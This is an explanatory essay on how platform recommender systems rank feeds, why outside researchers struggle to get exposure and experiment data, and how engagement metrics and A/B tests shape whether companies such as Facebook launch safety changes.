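# Outside access to platform recommender systems, and the incentives behind platform safety work

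## What is a recommender system, and what must an outsider see to study one?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as posts, videos or products. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s, and they now drive Facebook's feed, YouTube's home page and nearly everything on TikTok. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually has no query from the user to work from, so the company that runs it is much freer to decide what to show.

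Critics have linked recommender systems to political polarisation, depression in teenagers and the spread of false news. Defenders point to the musicians and small creators who found an audience through them. Both sides have little evidence, because the companies hold nearly all the data and run nearly all the experiments that could settle the matter. What outsiders would need to see to gather better evidence depends on how a platform assembles a feed.

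### How a feed comes about

The large platforms build their feeds in much the same way, though the details differ. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design, drawing on the experience of co-authors who worked on such systems in industry. X, formerly Twitter, published much of its code in 2023 and released a rewritten version in 2026.

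The process begins with a pool of items, after moderators and automated checks have removed those that break the platform's rules. The pool can contain billions of items, too many to examine one by one while a user waits, so a fast, rough search picks out a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X (2026) describes two main sources of candidates in the notes to its current code: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from elsewhere that resemble what the user has engaged with.

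Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, lingering over the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The estimates are based on engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Roughly, the model works out how similar people reacted to similar posts. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates data on over half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are poor for any single post. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the items shown to them, and on TikTok with a little over one in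 twenty.

The platform then has to turn a set of probabilities into a single order. It uses a ranking objective, the formula that combines the predictions about a user's reactions into one score for each item:

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of reaction i, predicted from data, and wᵢ is the weight that people at the company choose for that reaction. The sum runs over all reactions. Blocking and reporting carry negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower.

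Suppose the formula counts only likes and comments. Post A, a holiday photo, has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment. Post B, a jab at a politician, has a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a comment. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 15, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 0.75 = 0.79, so B goes first. If both count 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A goes first. With the same posts and the same user, the order flips when the comment weight passes 1.5.

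In practice, Facebook and Twitter have both given some interactions far more weight than others. Facebook's 2018 formula counted a reshare thirty times as much as a like. The company cut that to 1.5 times in 2020 but kept a high weight on comments. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that, according to notes released with Twitter's 2023 code, the weight on replies was 27 times the weight on likes. For replies that drew a reaction from the author of the original post, the multiple was 150.

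After scoring posts, X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one account does not fill the screen, then filters out deleted posts, spam and gore. The platform logs what it showed and how the user responded, and engineers retrain the model on these records. This loop makes the system hard to study. The training data only cover items that earlier versions of the system ranked high enough to appear, and people pay more attention to the top of a feed regardless of what is there, so a click depends partly on the user and partly on the ranking.

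### Recommender alignment

A click does not prove that the user was glad to see the item. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else, but the correlation is often weak. Recommender alignment means making the ranking objective serve the interests of users and society, which raw engagement measures poorly. Companies still rely on engagement, partly for commercial reasons and partly because the data arrives immediately for every item in every feed. Long-term satisfaction is harder to use because nobody can trace it to a single post.

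Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* made an early case for the field in 2019. They wrote for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. They wanted recommender systems to serve what users would choose if they had more information and more time to think. Their ideas included a monthly summary in which users could set how much of their time should go to politics, sport or education, and a system that takes goals in plain language, such as getting fit. They also saw this work as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most tasks. They guessed that success would solve 1–10% of that larger problem, though Vendrov expressed very low confidence in such figures.

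In 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems was weak and speculative, though they thought their main argument survived. This is awkward for anyone who wants to redesign feeds, because it is hard to tell whether a change makes things better or worse without knowing what harm the system does.

Stray and colleagues consider creators, the platform and people who never open the app, as well as users. These groups' values conflict, since one person's free expression can leave another feeling threatened. Somebody has to choose between those values and turn the choice into something a computer can measure. In their example, a news service wants more political diversity. Staff ask raters whether a set of articles offers constructive contributions from several perspectives, train a model on the answers and use its output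 in the ranking. They test the new version on a small group of users, debate any drop in other measures internally, and set a limit on how far later changes may reduce the gain. Somebody also has to keep checking the measure, because once engineers optimise for it, it tends to drift away from the value it was meant to capture (Goodhart's law). An outsider who sees only the finished feed can't observe any of this process.

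Two recent studies of X suggest that the gap between engagement and users' values can be wide. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed 715 users about their personal values and compared each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, with the algorithmic "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with the user's values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose the values they wanted and re-ranked their feeds to match. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.06 (1 means identical orders, 0 unrelated orders and −1 a complete reversal). Both studies depend on what people say they value, and a feed that matches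 those values could still bore them or do little more than echo their tastes. But the results make it hard to treat engagement as a neutral measure of what users want.

### What an outsider would have to see

In the example of posts A and B, a researcher might suspect that the platform's feed favours quarrels. How well the researcher can test this depends on what the platform discloses.

Public posts are the easiest data to obtain. Anyone can read them, and some platforms offer researchers an API, an interface through which a program can request data. Researchers can count how many jabs at politicians people write and how many comments each one draws, but these counts reveal little about the feed. Five hundred comments on post B might mean that ten thousand people saw it and 5% replied, or that fifty thousand saw it and 1% did. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) also compared what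 users see with what research APIs return and judged the researchers' view "partial and distorted". The API data leaned towards material that was still on the platform and lacked metadata that researchers need to understand what the platform had done.

Exposure data are records of what the platform showed each user, as distinct from what people posted. With them, the researcher could tell who saw post B and how often, and whether fifteen-year-olds were shown it more than their parents were. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a case study of TikTok, concluded that APIs and data donation, in which users give researchers their own platform records, are not enough to study risks to elections. Approved researchers in the EU can now request data including content exposure and engagement history, as Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025) sets out.

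Even complete exposure data would not show whether the feed had amplified post B, because amplification is measured against a baseline. Stray and colleagues accept that a chronological feed can serve as the baseline for Twitter, which began with one, but see no natural equivalent for YouTube or Spotify. Another option is to compare a type of post's share of what people see with its share of everything on the platform. But someone who floods the platform with spam increases spam's share of everything on it, so the measured amplification of spam falls even if more people see it.

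To learn why B beat A, the researcher needs the predictions and the weights. If the logs held both, the researcher could easily set the comment weight to 1 and re-sort a million old feeds without touching the live system. But re-sorting doesn't capture what happens once the weights change for real, when users react to different posts, creators write different ones, and the model retrains on the results. Facebook introduced its 2018 formula to favour friends and family over media and brands. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and Narayanan concludes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the change had done the opposite of what Facebook intended. A researcher re-sorting old feeds would probably not have foreseen this.

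Even with a platform's code, an outsider may be unable to tell how it ranks posts, as X's releases show. Bekavac and Mayer studied the September 2025 version, some 615,000 lines, tracing decisions from the finished feed back to their source. In thirteen places they could go no further because live code depended on a model, list or setting that X had not published. All thirty ranking weights were set to zero in the public copy, and the real values were kept elsewhere. In 2023, the code multiplied the score of a subscriber with the paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. Those multipliers no longer run in the 2025 version, but the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X can tell whether it raises a post's ranking or by how much.

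A researcher with the code learns which mechanisms exist and where to look, but not how strong their effects are. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use. Access to the production model would provide some of the missing information, because the researcher could score the same post with and without the checkmark. X's 2026 release, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse, includes a miniature ranking model that anyone can run.

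With everything described so far, the researcher could describe the feed and explain its order, but could not determine how it affects people. That requires comparing users who got one feed with otherwise similar users who got another. Ordinary records don't allow this comparison because the feed adapts to each user. For example, someone who is already angry comments on angry posts, so the model shows them more. The logs then show a strong link between anger and angry posts, even if the posts had no effect.

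An A/B test is a randomised experiment in which some users get a changed product and others do not. Because chance decides who is in which group, a clear difference between large groups must come from the change. Platforms run these tests routinely, and the results of past ones would give researchers causal findings without anyone running a new experiment. Facebook, for example, found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. However, an archive of tests covers only the changes the company chose to try and the outcomes it chose to record. If nobody asked users during a 2023 test whether the new ranking made them miserable, researchers cannot find out from that test's data now.

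Internal documents are evidence of what staff knew, which options they considered and why managers picked one. Facebook's weights are public only because the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked documents containing them. Few of those documents date from after the first half of 2020, so outsiders do not know whether the company later made major changes to the weights. Without supporting data, a memo that warns of harm establishes only that somebody at the company believed in the harm.

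Outsiders can choose both what to change and which outcome to measure only if they can run new experiments. For example, a researcher could ask the platform to give comments less weight in its ranking for a random tenth of users, then survey everyone three months later. Stray and colleagues argue that answering many of the most important questions about recommender systems requires either private platform data or experiments on the platform itself.

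Good substitutes exist but are scarce. If a company launches a new ranking in some regions months before others, for reasons that have nothing to do with the users there, the timing can stand in for random assignment. Researchers can also experiment with things they control. In one American study, they paid people to stay off social media for several weeks, and measures of disagreement over political issues fell slightly. An attempt to replicate it in Bosnia and Herzegovina found more ethnic polarisation among those who stayed away. Studies like these measure the effect of the whole platform, so they cannot isolate the effect of the ranking.

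Experiments can also miss society-wide harms, because they assume that what happens to one user does not affect another. If a feed degrades an election or a country's journalism, it affects the test and control groups alike, so comparing them may show no difference. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan says that such harms are impossible to measure this way even in theory. Randomising whole towns instead of individuals might detect some of them, but is unlikely to detect an effect on national politics.

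### The Digital Services Act in outline

For years outsiders got non-public data only when a company chose to offer it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, has made some of that sharing mandatory. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, meaning platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated. The total reached 28 when the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and minors. The law lists the design of recommender systems as a factor in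 those risks. The platforms' other duties include independent audits, a feed option that does not rely on profiling, and data access for researchers, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the DSA there and vets researchers who want non-public data. The Coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision on such a request, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The Commission designates the very large platforms and enforces their special duties. It can demand information, open an investigation, accept binding commitments from the company and, if it finds a breach, fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It does not rule on individual complaints from researchers whom a platform has refused public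 data, but it uses those complaints to judge whether the refusals amount to a systemic breach.

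## Why do the companies hold most of the evidence?

Companies hold most of the evidence partly because the only full record of who saw what is in the logs they use to retrain their ranking models, and they keep those logs on their own servers. Even a regulator has to ask them for the data. In February 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had come across harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

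Experiments are even harder for outsiders to run, because only the company can change the live ranking. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a systematic review of 176 audits of public-facing algorithms, counts just three that involved experiments run by a platform, one each by Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn.

Companies can share copies of their logs and publish their test results, but they seldom do. The usual explanations are privacy law, trade secrecy, terms of service and the long absence of any duty to share.

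### Law, contracts and the lack of a duty

Privacy law matters most for exposure data. A list of the videos someone has watched can reveal their religion, an illness or their sexuality, and deleting the name does not always hide whose list it is. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts what companies may do with such records, though it makes some allowances for research. But the GDPR only protects information about identifiable people, so it does not stop a company from publishing its ranking weights or the average result of an A/B test on a million users. Companies rarely publish those either.

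The GDPR also did not stop Twitter from sharing public posts. In 2021 the company gave academics free access to its full archive of public tweets, and *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) reports that the new interface could return almost complete samples. Twitter withdrew that access in 2023, while the same privacy law was in force.

Trade secret law covers the weights and the test results. It lets a company act against someone who takes them, but it does not forbid the company to publish them, as Twitter did with some of its weights in 2023. Companies have respectable reasons for secrecy, since rivals could copy a good formula and spammers could write posts to suit it. Companies also have less respectable reasons. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, observe that platforms have little incentive to share data when the findings may reflect badly on them.

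Terms of service also limit what outsiders can collect. Many platforms forbid scraping, which means copying posts from a site with software, and a researcher who does it anyway risks a lawsuit or a lost account. The official research tools come with contracts too. TikTok's forbids researchers to combine its data with outside information about individual users, so a team that has surveyed a thousand TikTok users cannot match their answers to the company's records. These rules explain some of the gaps in what outsiders know about posts, but much less of what they don't know about experiments, because scraping would not reveal the results of an A/B test.

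The companies therefore decided who got access. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* that, before the DSA, access depended on a platform's goodwill or on personal relationships. After control of the servers, the lack of a duty to provide access is probably the most important reason the companies hold most of the evidence. Voluntary access could be generous, but a company could end it whenever its interests changed.

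### How voluntary access shrank

From around 2010, many platforms opened APIs, mainly for businesses. A firm might use YouTube's to upload videos automatically, and research was a side benefit. The main exception was Twitter's API, which was free, had few restrictions and eventually included a track built for academics. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, in fields from engineering to public health. Even then, Twitter shared posts and reactions to them but kept the logs of what each user saw inside the company.

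A notorious flaw in Facebook's API let app makers collect data on the people who installed their apps and on those people's friends. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to gather such data and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people, most of whom had never opened the quiz.

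When the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, Facebook sharply restricted its main API. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, this left no way to collect Facebook data systematically without violating the company's terms. But Facebook had already ended the practice behind the leak in 2015, when it stopped apps from harvesting friends' data. Much of what researchers lost in 2018 was access to public pages and groups, which had little to do with the leak.

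In 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company ended free access, dismantled the academic programme and set the price of its top tier at $42,000 a month. Cheaper tiers ranged from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million, so collecting ten million tweets on the $5,000 tier would have taken ten months and cost $50,000. Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who kept their existing datasets, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). Reddit soon put similar restrictions on its own free API. By then, user posts had become valuable for training large language models, which Mimizuka and colleagues see as another reason platforms grew more careful about giving posts away.

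### What CrowdTangle showed

CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts and the reactions to them, was the main source of Facebook and Instagram data still open to outsiders after 2018. Fan recounts in *Citing CrowdTangle Data* that Facebook bought the tool in 2016, made it free and widened access from 300 media partners to more than 10,000, then opened it to academics and fact-checkers from 2019.

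According to its help pages, CrowdTangle covered more than seven million Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles, and over two million Instagram accounts. It automatically included public groups with at least 2,000 members in the United States, but groups elsewhere needed 95,000. Smaller groups were missing unless a user added them by hand.

With CrowdTangle, a journalist could see who had published each post and when, and how many likes, comments and shares it had at any moment. This was enough to follow a rumour from page to page within hours. But the tool never showed how many people had seen a post, who they were or whether they had clicked on its link. Fan warns that nobody can reliably work out a post's views from its interactions. CrowdTangle also left out ordinary personal profiles, disappearing stories and anything that Facebook had removed, and it held no predictions, ranking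 weights or experiments.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, disbanded the CrowdTangle team, stopped accepting new users and shut the tool down on 14 August 2024. According to Nieman Lab, Meta argued that people had used CrowdTangle to produce inaccurate and incomplete reports about Facebook. The complaint had some merit, because the posts with the most comments are not necessarily the ones the most people saw. But Meta had the view counts all along and could have added them to the tool.

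### What Meta and TikTok offer now

Meta added view counts to CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library. On Facebook, Meta counts a view when a post is fully visible, or fills at least half the height of the screen, for a quarter of a second. It gives no figure for posts with fewer than 100 views. Researchers can now tell whether a post with 500 comments had ten thousand views or fifty thousand, but not who the viewers were, how often the same person came back to it, or why the ranking system showed it to them.

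The Library covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp Channels, in most cases from accounts with at least 100 followers. A French data centre, CASD, reviews applications, and Meta does not ask to see papers before publication. Researchers who want to run their own code must do so in a secure environment. Meta's environment is free. The alternative at the University of Michigan now costs $371 a month, plus a $1,000 setup fee for new users, according to SOMAR (2026), the archive that runs it.

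Commercial newsrooms were CrowdTangle's first users, but they cannot apply for access to the new tool. In 2024, Columbia Journalism Review reported on a joint investigation that compared the two tools and judged the new one less transparent and less accessible.

Coverage has improved since then. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* used an artificial account to collect the posts Instagram recommended to it between July and November 2024. Almost half came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, the cut-off for full access during much of that period. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 that November and to 100 a year later, which would have cut the missing share of this sample to 11% and then to 2.5%. But researchers can still download Instagram posts only from verified accounts or those with at least 25,000 followers, and must analyse the rest inside Meta's tools.

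A more persistent gap is in the information attached to each post. For one Instagram post, the user's browser received 236 data fields, while the Library's API returned 100. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record fact-checks, limits on sharing and demotion in the feed, which someone studying the ranking would want.

TikTok opened its Research API to Europeans in July 2023. The API supplies public videos' descriptions and their counts of views, likes, comments and shares, but not the feeds in which people saw them. Bai and Gu (2026) tested it on 6,373 videos and found that it retrieved more of them than manual collection or commercial analytics, and provided eight variables unavailable elsewhere. But its view counts were systematically too low, and transcripts covered only about a tenth of the material.

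TikTok's research API leaves out some public videos. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, started with about 260,000 videos from users' donated viewing histories. Even after repeated attempts, one in eight was public on TikTok but missing from the API. The missing videos included advertisements, videos by Canadian creators and one with more than 30 million views in which TikTok's chief executive responded to a proposed American ban. TikTok documents the Canadian exclusion, but the team found no explanation for many of the other missing videos. The API returned no reason when a video was missing, so the team had to scrape TikTok to find out which ones were still online.

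The API is also open only to institutions in the United States, the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian research group that therefore cannot use it. KInIT, a Slovak non-profit institute, reports in *When Research APIs Close the Door* that it waited 21 months for working access to TikTok data, even though it is in the EU.

Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that have since disappeared from the platform. This protects users who change their minds, but it removes some of the evidence of harm. In a sample of TikTok recommendations from around the German election of February 2025, 54% of the political posts were still online in early March, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the missing posts had already passed a million plays, and without them the election would have looked calmer to a researcher who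 began work in March than it did to users.

### The companies' reasons for closing access

The companies' privacy argument for withholding data is a serious one, since the Cambridge Analytica data leaked through an academic. But the companies also sell data. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that platforms had called their data too sensitive to share with researchers while regularly selling it to customers. A fee of $42,000 a month keeps out researchers who can't afford it, but doesn't prevent those who can from handling the data carelessly.

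Privacy is a good reason for a company to guard exposure data, such as private viewing histories, even if it sells access to public posts. It is a weak reason to close an API to those public posts when the company will open it again for a fee.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to restrict access. Bulk access that helps a public health researcher would also help a spammer, or a firm that wants free text to train its AI. But a company can vet academics and bind them by contract, as Meta and TikTok do. And commercial scraping firms obtain richer data than academics are allowed to have, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, so the restrictions most affect people who follow the rules.

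The companies also have reason to worry about cost, because staff have to document the data, answer questions and keep the systems secure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that X described Ofcom's demands as the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. When Meta closed CrowdTangle, it said it wanted to concentrate its resources on the new tools. That is a sensible reason not to run two products, but it does not explain why Meta offered the new one to fewer kinds of user, or why the new one lacks labels that Instagram already sends to every user's browser.

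### What researchers ended up studying

Researchers have tended to study platforms whose data they could get, so much of what is known about social media is about people who posted on Twitter. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review of forecasting studies, found that Twitter was by far the most studied platform, largely because its data were easy to get. In a later review of attempts to detect mental illness from posts, *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024), 63.8% of the studies used Twitter. *Revealing Patient-Reported Experiences in Healthcare from Social Media using the DAPMAV Framework* (2022) searched Google Scholar and found slightly more research on Twitter than on Facebook, which had almost ten times as many users.

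After Twitter began charging for access to its data, the number of studies using that data fell by 13%, having previously grown by a median of 25% a year. The price may not explain the whole drop, since the platform was also changing and some researchers may have lost interest. But the full effect may also be larger, because Murtfeldt and colleagues think much of the 2024 research relied on data collected before free access ended. Researchers who study bots can still test their detection software on old tweets, but they can't reliably test it on the bots that are active now.

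Audits are similarly skewed. Of the 176 audits in *WEIRD Audits?*, 67 examined Google Search and 31 YouTube, while five examined TikTok and two Instagram. Anyone can type a query into Google and save the results. About half the audits collected results without any personalisation, which are little help in understanding a feed built around one person's habits. Three-quarters of the audits focused on English, and none focused on Hindi.

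Limited access does not explain every gap in the evidence. When Mimizuka and colleagues asked researchers why they had not applied for platform data, 26 said they were not interested in Booking.com's. Only one said this about X's, while 15 objected to X's application process. Researchers may neglect shopping and travel sites partly because few want to study them, but that is hardly true of the big social networks.

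The deepest skew is towards posts and away from the system that ranks them. With an archive of tweets, a researcher can study what people wrote, how a rumour spread and who replied to whom, and thousands did. Questions about why a user saw one post and not another need data that no API offered. Researchers at Stanford who wanted to see election rumours in TikTok's "For You" feed had analysts scroll through it themselves, as they explain in Stanford FSI's *TikTok just announced the data it's willing to share. What's missing?*

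## When does making a feed safer pay the company?

Platforms run A/B tests on ranking changes and launch the ones whose results are good enough. Safety changes go through the same process, so whether they launch depends largely on what the company measures and how much loss it will accept.

### How a team decides whether to launch

The core measures are usually sessions (how often people open the app), time spent, retention (whether they keep coming back) and revenue. A change can improve one and worsen another. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Their experience got worse, but Facebook made more money, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021).

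The length of the test also matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Tests used to decide whether to launch a change typically last one or two weeks. Companies also run holdback tests, in which some users go without a team's new features for six to twelve months, to measure the features' combined effect.

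Suppose a ranking change cuts users' exposure to harmful posts by 10% and sessions by 0.2%. If the company earns $100 billion a year from advertising, and that revenue falls in proportion to sessions, the change costs it $200 million a year. These figures are invented, as are the launch rules and results below.

| Launch rule | What the team finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No statistically significant fall in sessions, with 100,000 users in each group | The margin of error is ±0.9%, so the fall is too small to detect | Launch |
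| The same rule, with 10 million users in each group | The margin of error is ±0.09%, so the fall is clear | Drop |
| Sessions may fall by up to 0.5% | The fall is within the limit | Launch |
| Each 1% cut in harmful exposure may cost up to 0.01% of sessions | A 10% cut may cost 0.1%, and this one costs 0.2% | Drop |
| Sessions must be no lower after a year | Users come back more often, and sessions end up 0.1% higher | Launch |

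(The margins assume that the standard deviation of sessions across users equals the average.)

The first two rows use the same change and the same rule, and differ only in the size of the test. Small losses add up, even under the 0.5% limit. Ten such changes in a row would reduce sessions by about 2% and harmful exposure by 65%. Many people would consider that trade worthwhile, but a team with a yearly target for sessions has little reason to make it.

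### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook has sometimes accepted a large loss on one measure. In January 2018, Facebook (2018) announced that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of the total, according to the American public broadcaster WGBH (2018), while daily users rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion.

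The same month, Facebook announced the formula that gave so much weight to comments and reshares, which it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented it as a sacrifice for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

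The change worked for the business. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as predicted, but that comments were declining more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. The benefit to users is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people that found no effect on general well-being. In other surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

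The formula also changed what people posted. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the formula had led the party to raise the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. An ordinary A/B test would miss this effect, because users in both groups see posts by the same party.

Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, wanted to weaken the part of the ranking formula that boosted posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests on political and health posts, the change reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those topics in spring 2020.

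The team then asked to extend it. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." That comes close to ruling out any change that reduces engagement, though "material" leaves room for a small loss.

In August 2021, after user surveys and criticism over the Capitol riot, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. The change moved Facebook towards what its staff had proposed about sixteen months earlier, when the company was under much less pressure.

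### The "bad for the world" test

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call a post bad if many people had seen it. Engineers trained a model to predict these answers and used it to demote posts.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook tested two versions of a change that demoted objectionable posts. The first made these posts less visible but also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. According to an internal summary, this drop "motivated us to try a different approach". The second demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

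The article gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the company tolerated, or how large a loss it avoided by doing so. A Facebook spokesman said the company never makes a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true in general, but here the staff gave sessions as the reason for trying again in their summary.

Safety tools also faced obstacles other than engagement. Employees developed one tool to tell users that they had interacted with false news, and another to demote posts that attract hateful comments. People familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives blocked the first and restricted the second because the tools would mostly have affected right-wing publishers and their readers. Guy Rosen, who oversaw integrity work, disputed this, saying that the first tool had worked less well than hoped and that the second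 could punish publishers for comments they had not written.

A company can also weaken a safety feature by making it optional. Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder, introduced in 2021, works only for people who turn it on. In August 2026 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that it was "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers must switch on for every trip, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the same trial, Instagram's director of product design conceded that the company knew fewer people would use such tools if they were off by default, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

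When Meta let users choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A feature that users must turn on themselves therefore does little for most of them, and it also puts little engagement at risk.

### Quality signals that pay off later

A short test can lead a team to drop a change that would eventually pay for itself. Platforms give posts quality scores for things like clickbait, spam and abuse, and these scores are the same for every viewer. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking that used fewer of these scores. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users.

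YouTube saw a faster turnaround when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. If both companies had decided whether to launch based on two weeks of data, they could easily have concluded that improving quality hurt the business.

Surveying users can also help. Facebook trained a model to predict whether people would call a post worth their time, and used the predictions to rank political content. In a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms at the workshop said at least one such survey model was linked to better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

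These findings and experiments with chronological feeds both support the view that self-interest already leads companies to do much of what makes feeds safer. When researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. These results count against the view that platforms simply maximise outrage, because the normal ranking, which includes quality scores as well as engagement predictions, kept people on the platforms longer and showed them a smaller share of content from untrustworthy sources.

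But the biggest effects in Facebook's two-year experiment came from the scores for clickbait and for "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to carry adverts. Clickbait and ad farms annoy the people who click on them, whereas someone who enjoys a false story about a politician they hate may not leave the platform because of it. Much of the public evidence also comes from leaked documents and executives' accounts, so outsiders don't know how many other quality signals failed to bring users back.

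A company acting in its own interest will add safety measures only until the next one costs more than it brings in. The current feed can therefore be much better than a crude alternative and still contain harm that would be unprofitable to remove. The stronger "bad for the world" model seems to have cost Facebook more than it brought in, at least on the short-term metrics the company used.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

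Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran an experiment without their help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension. The extension recorded everyone's normal activity for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks for about half of the participants, chosen at random. It hid any text that a machine-learning model predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, which was just under 7% of the posts and comments that the platforms would otherwise have shown.

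People with cleaner feeds used the platforms less. Active time fell by 9.2% (1.3 minutes a day) on Facebook and by 6.8% on YouTube. Time on Twitter did not clearly change, but people visited it 1.4 fewer times a day. They saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter, though the Twitter result is statistically weaker.

Some of the lost time went to competitors. Participants spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other social sites, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that makes its feed safer on its own may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals that don't. A rule that applied to every platform would reduce this loss.

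Participants with cleaner feeds also wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. If a platform cleaned up everyone's feed, toxicity might fall further as users stopped provoking one another. A test on a few hundred scattered people cannot measure that benefit or the effect it might have on retention.

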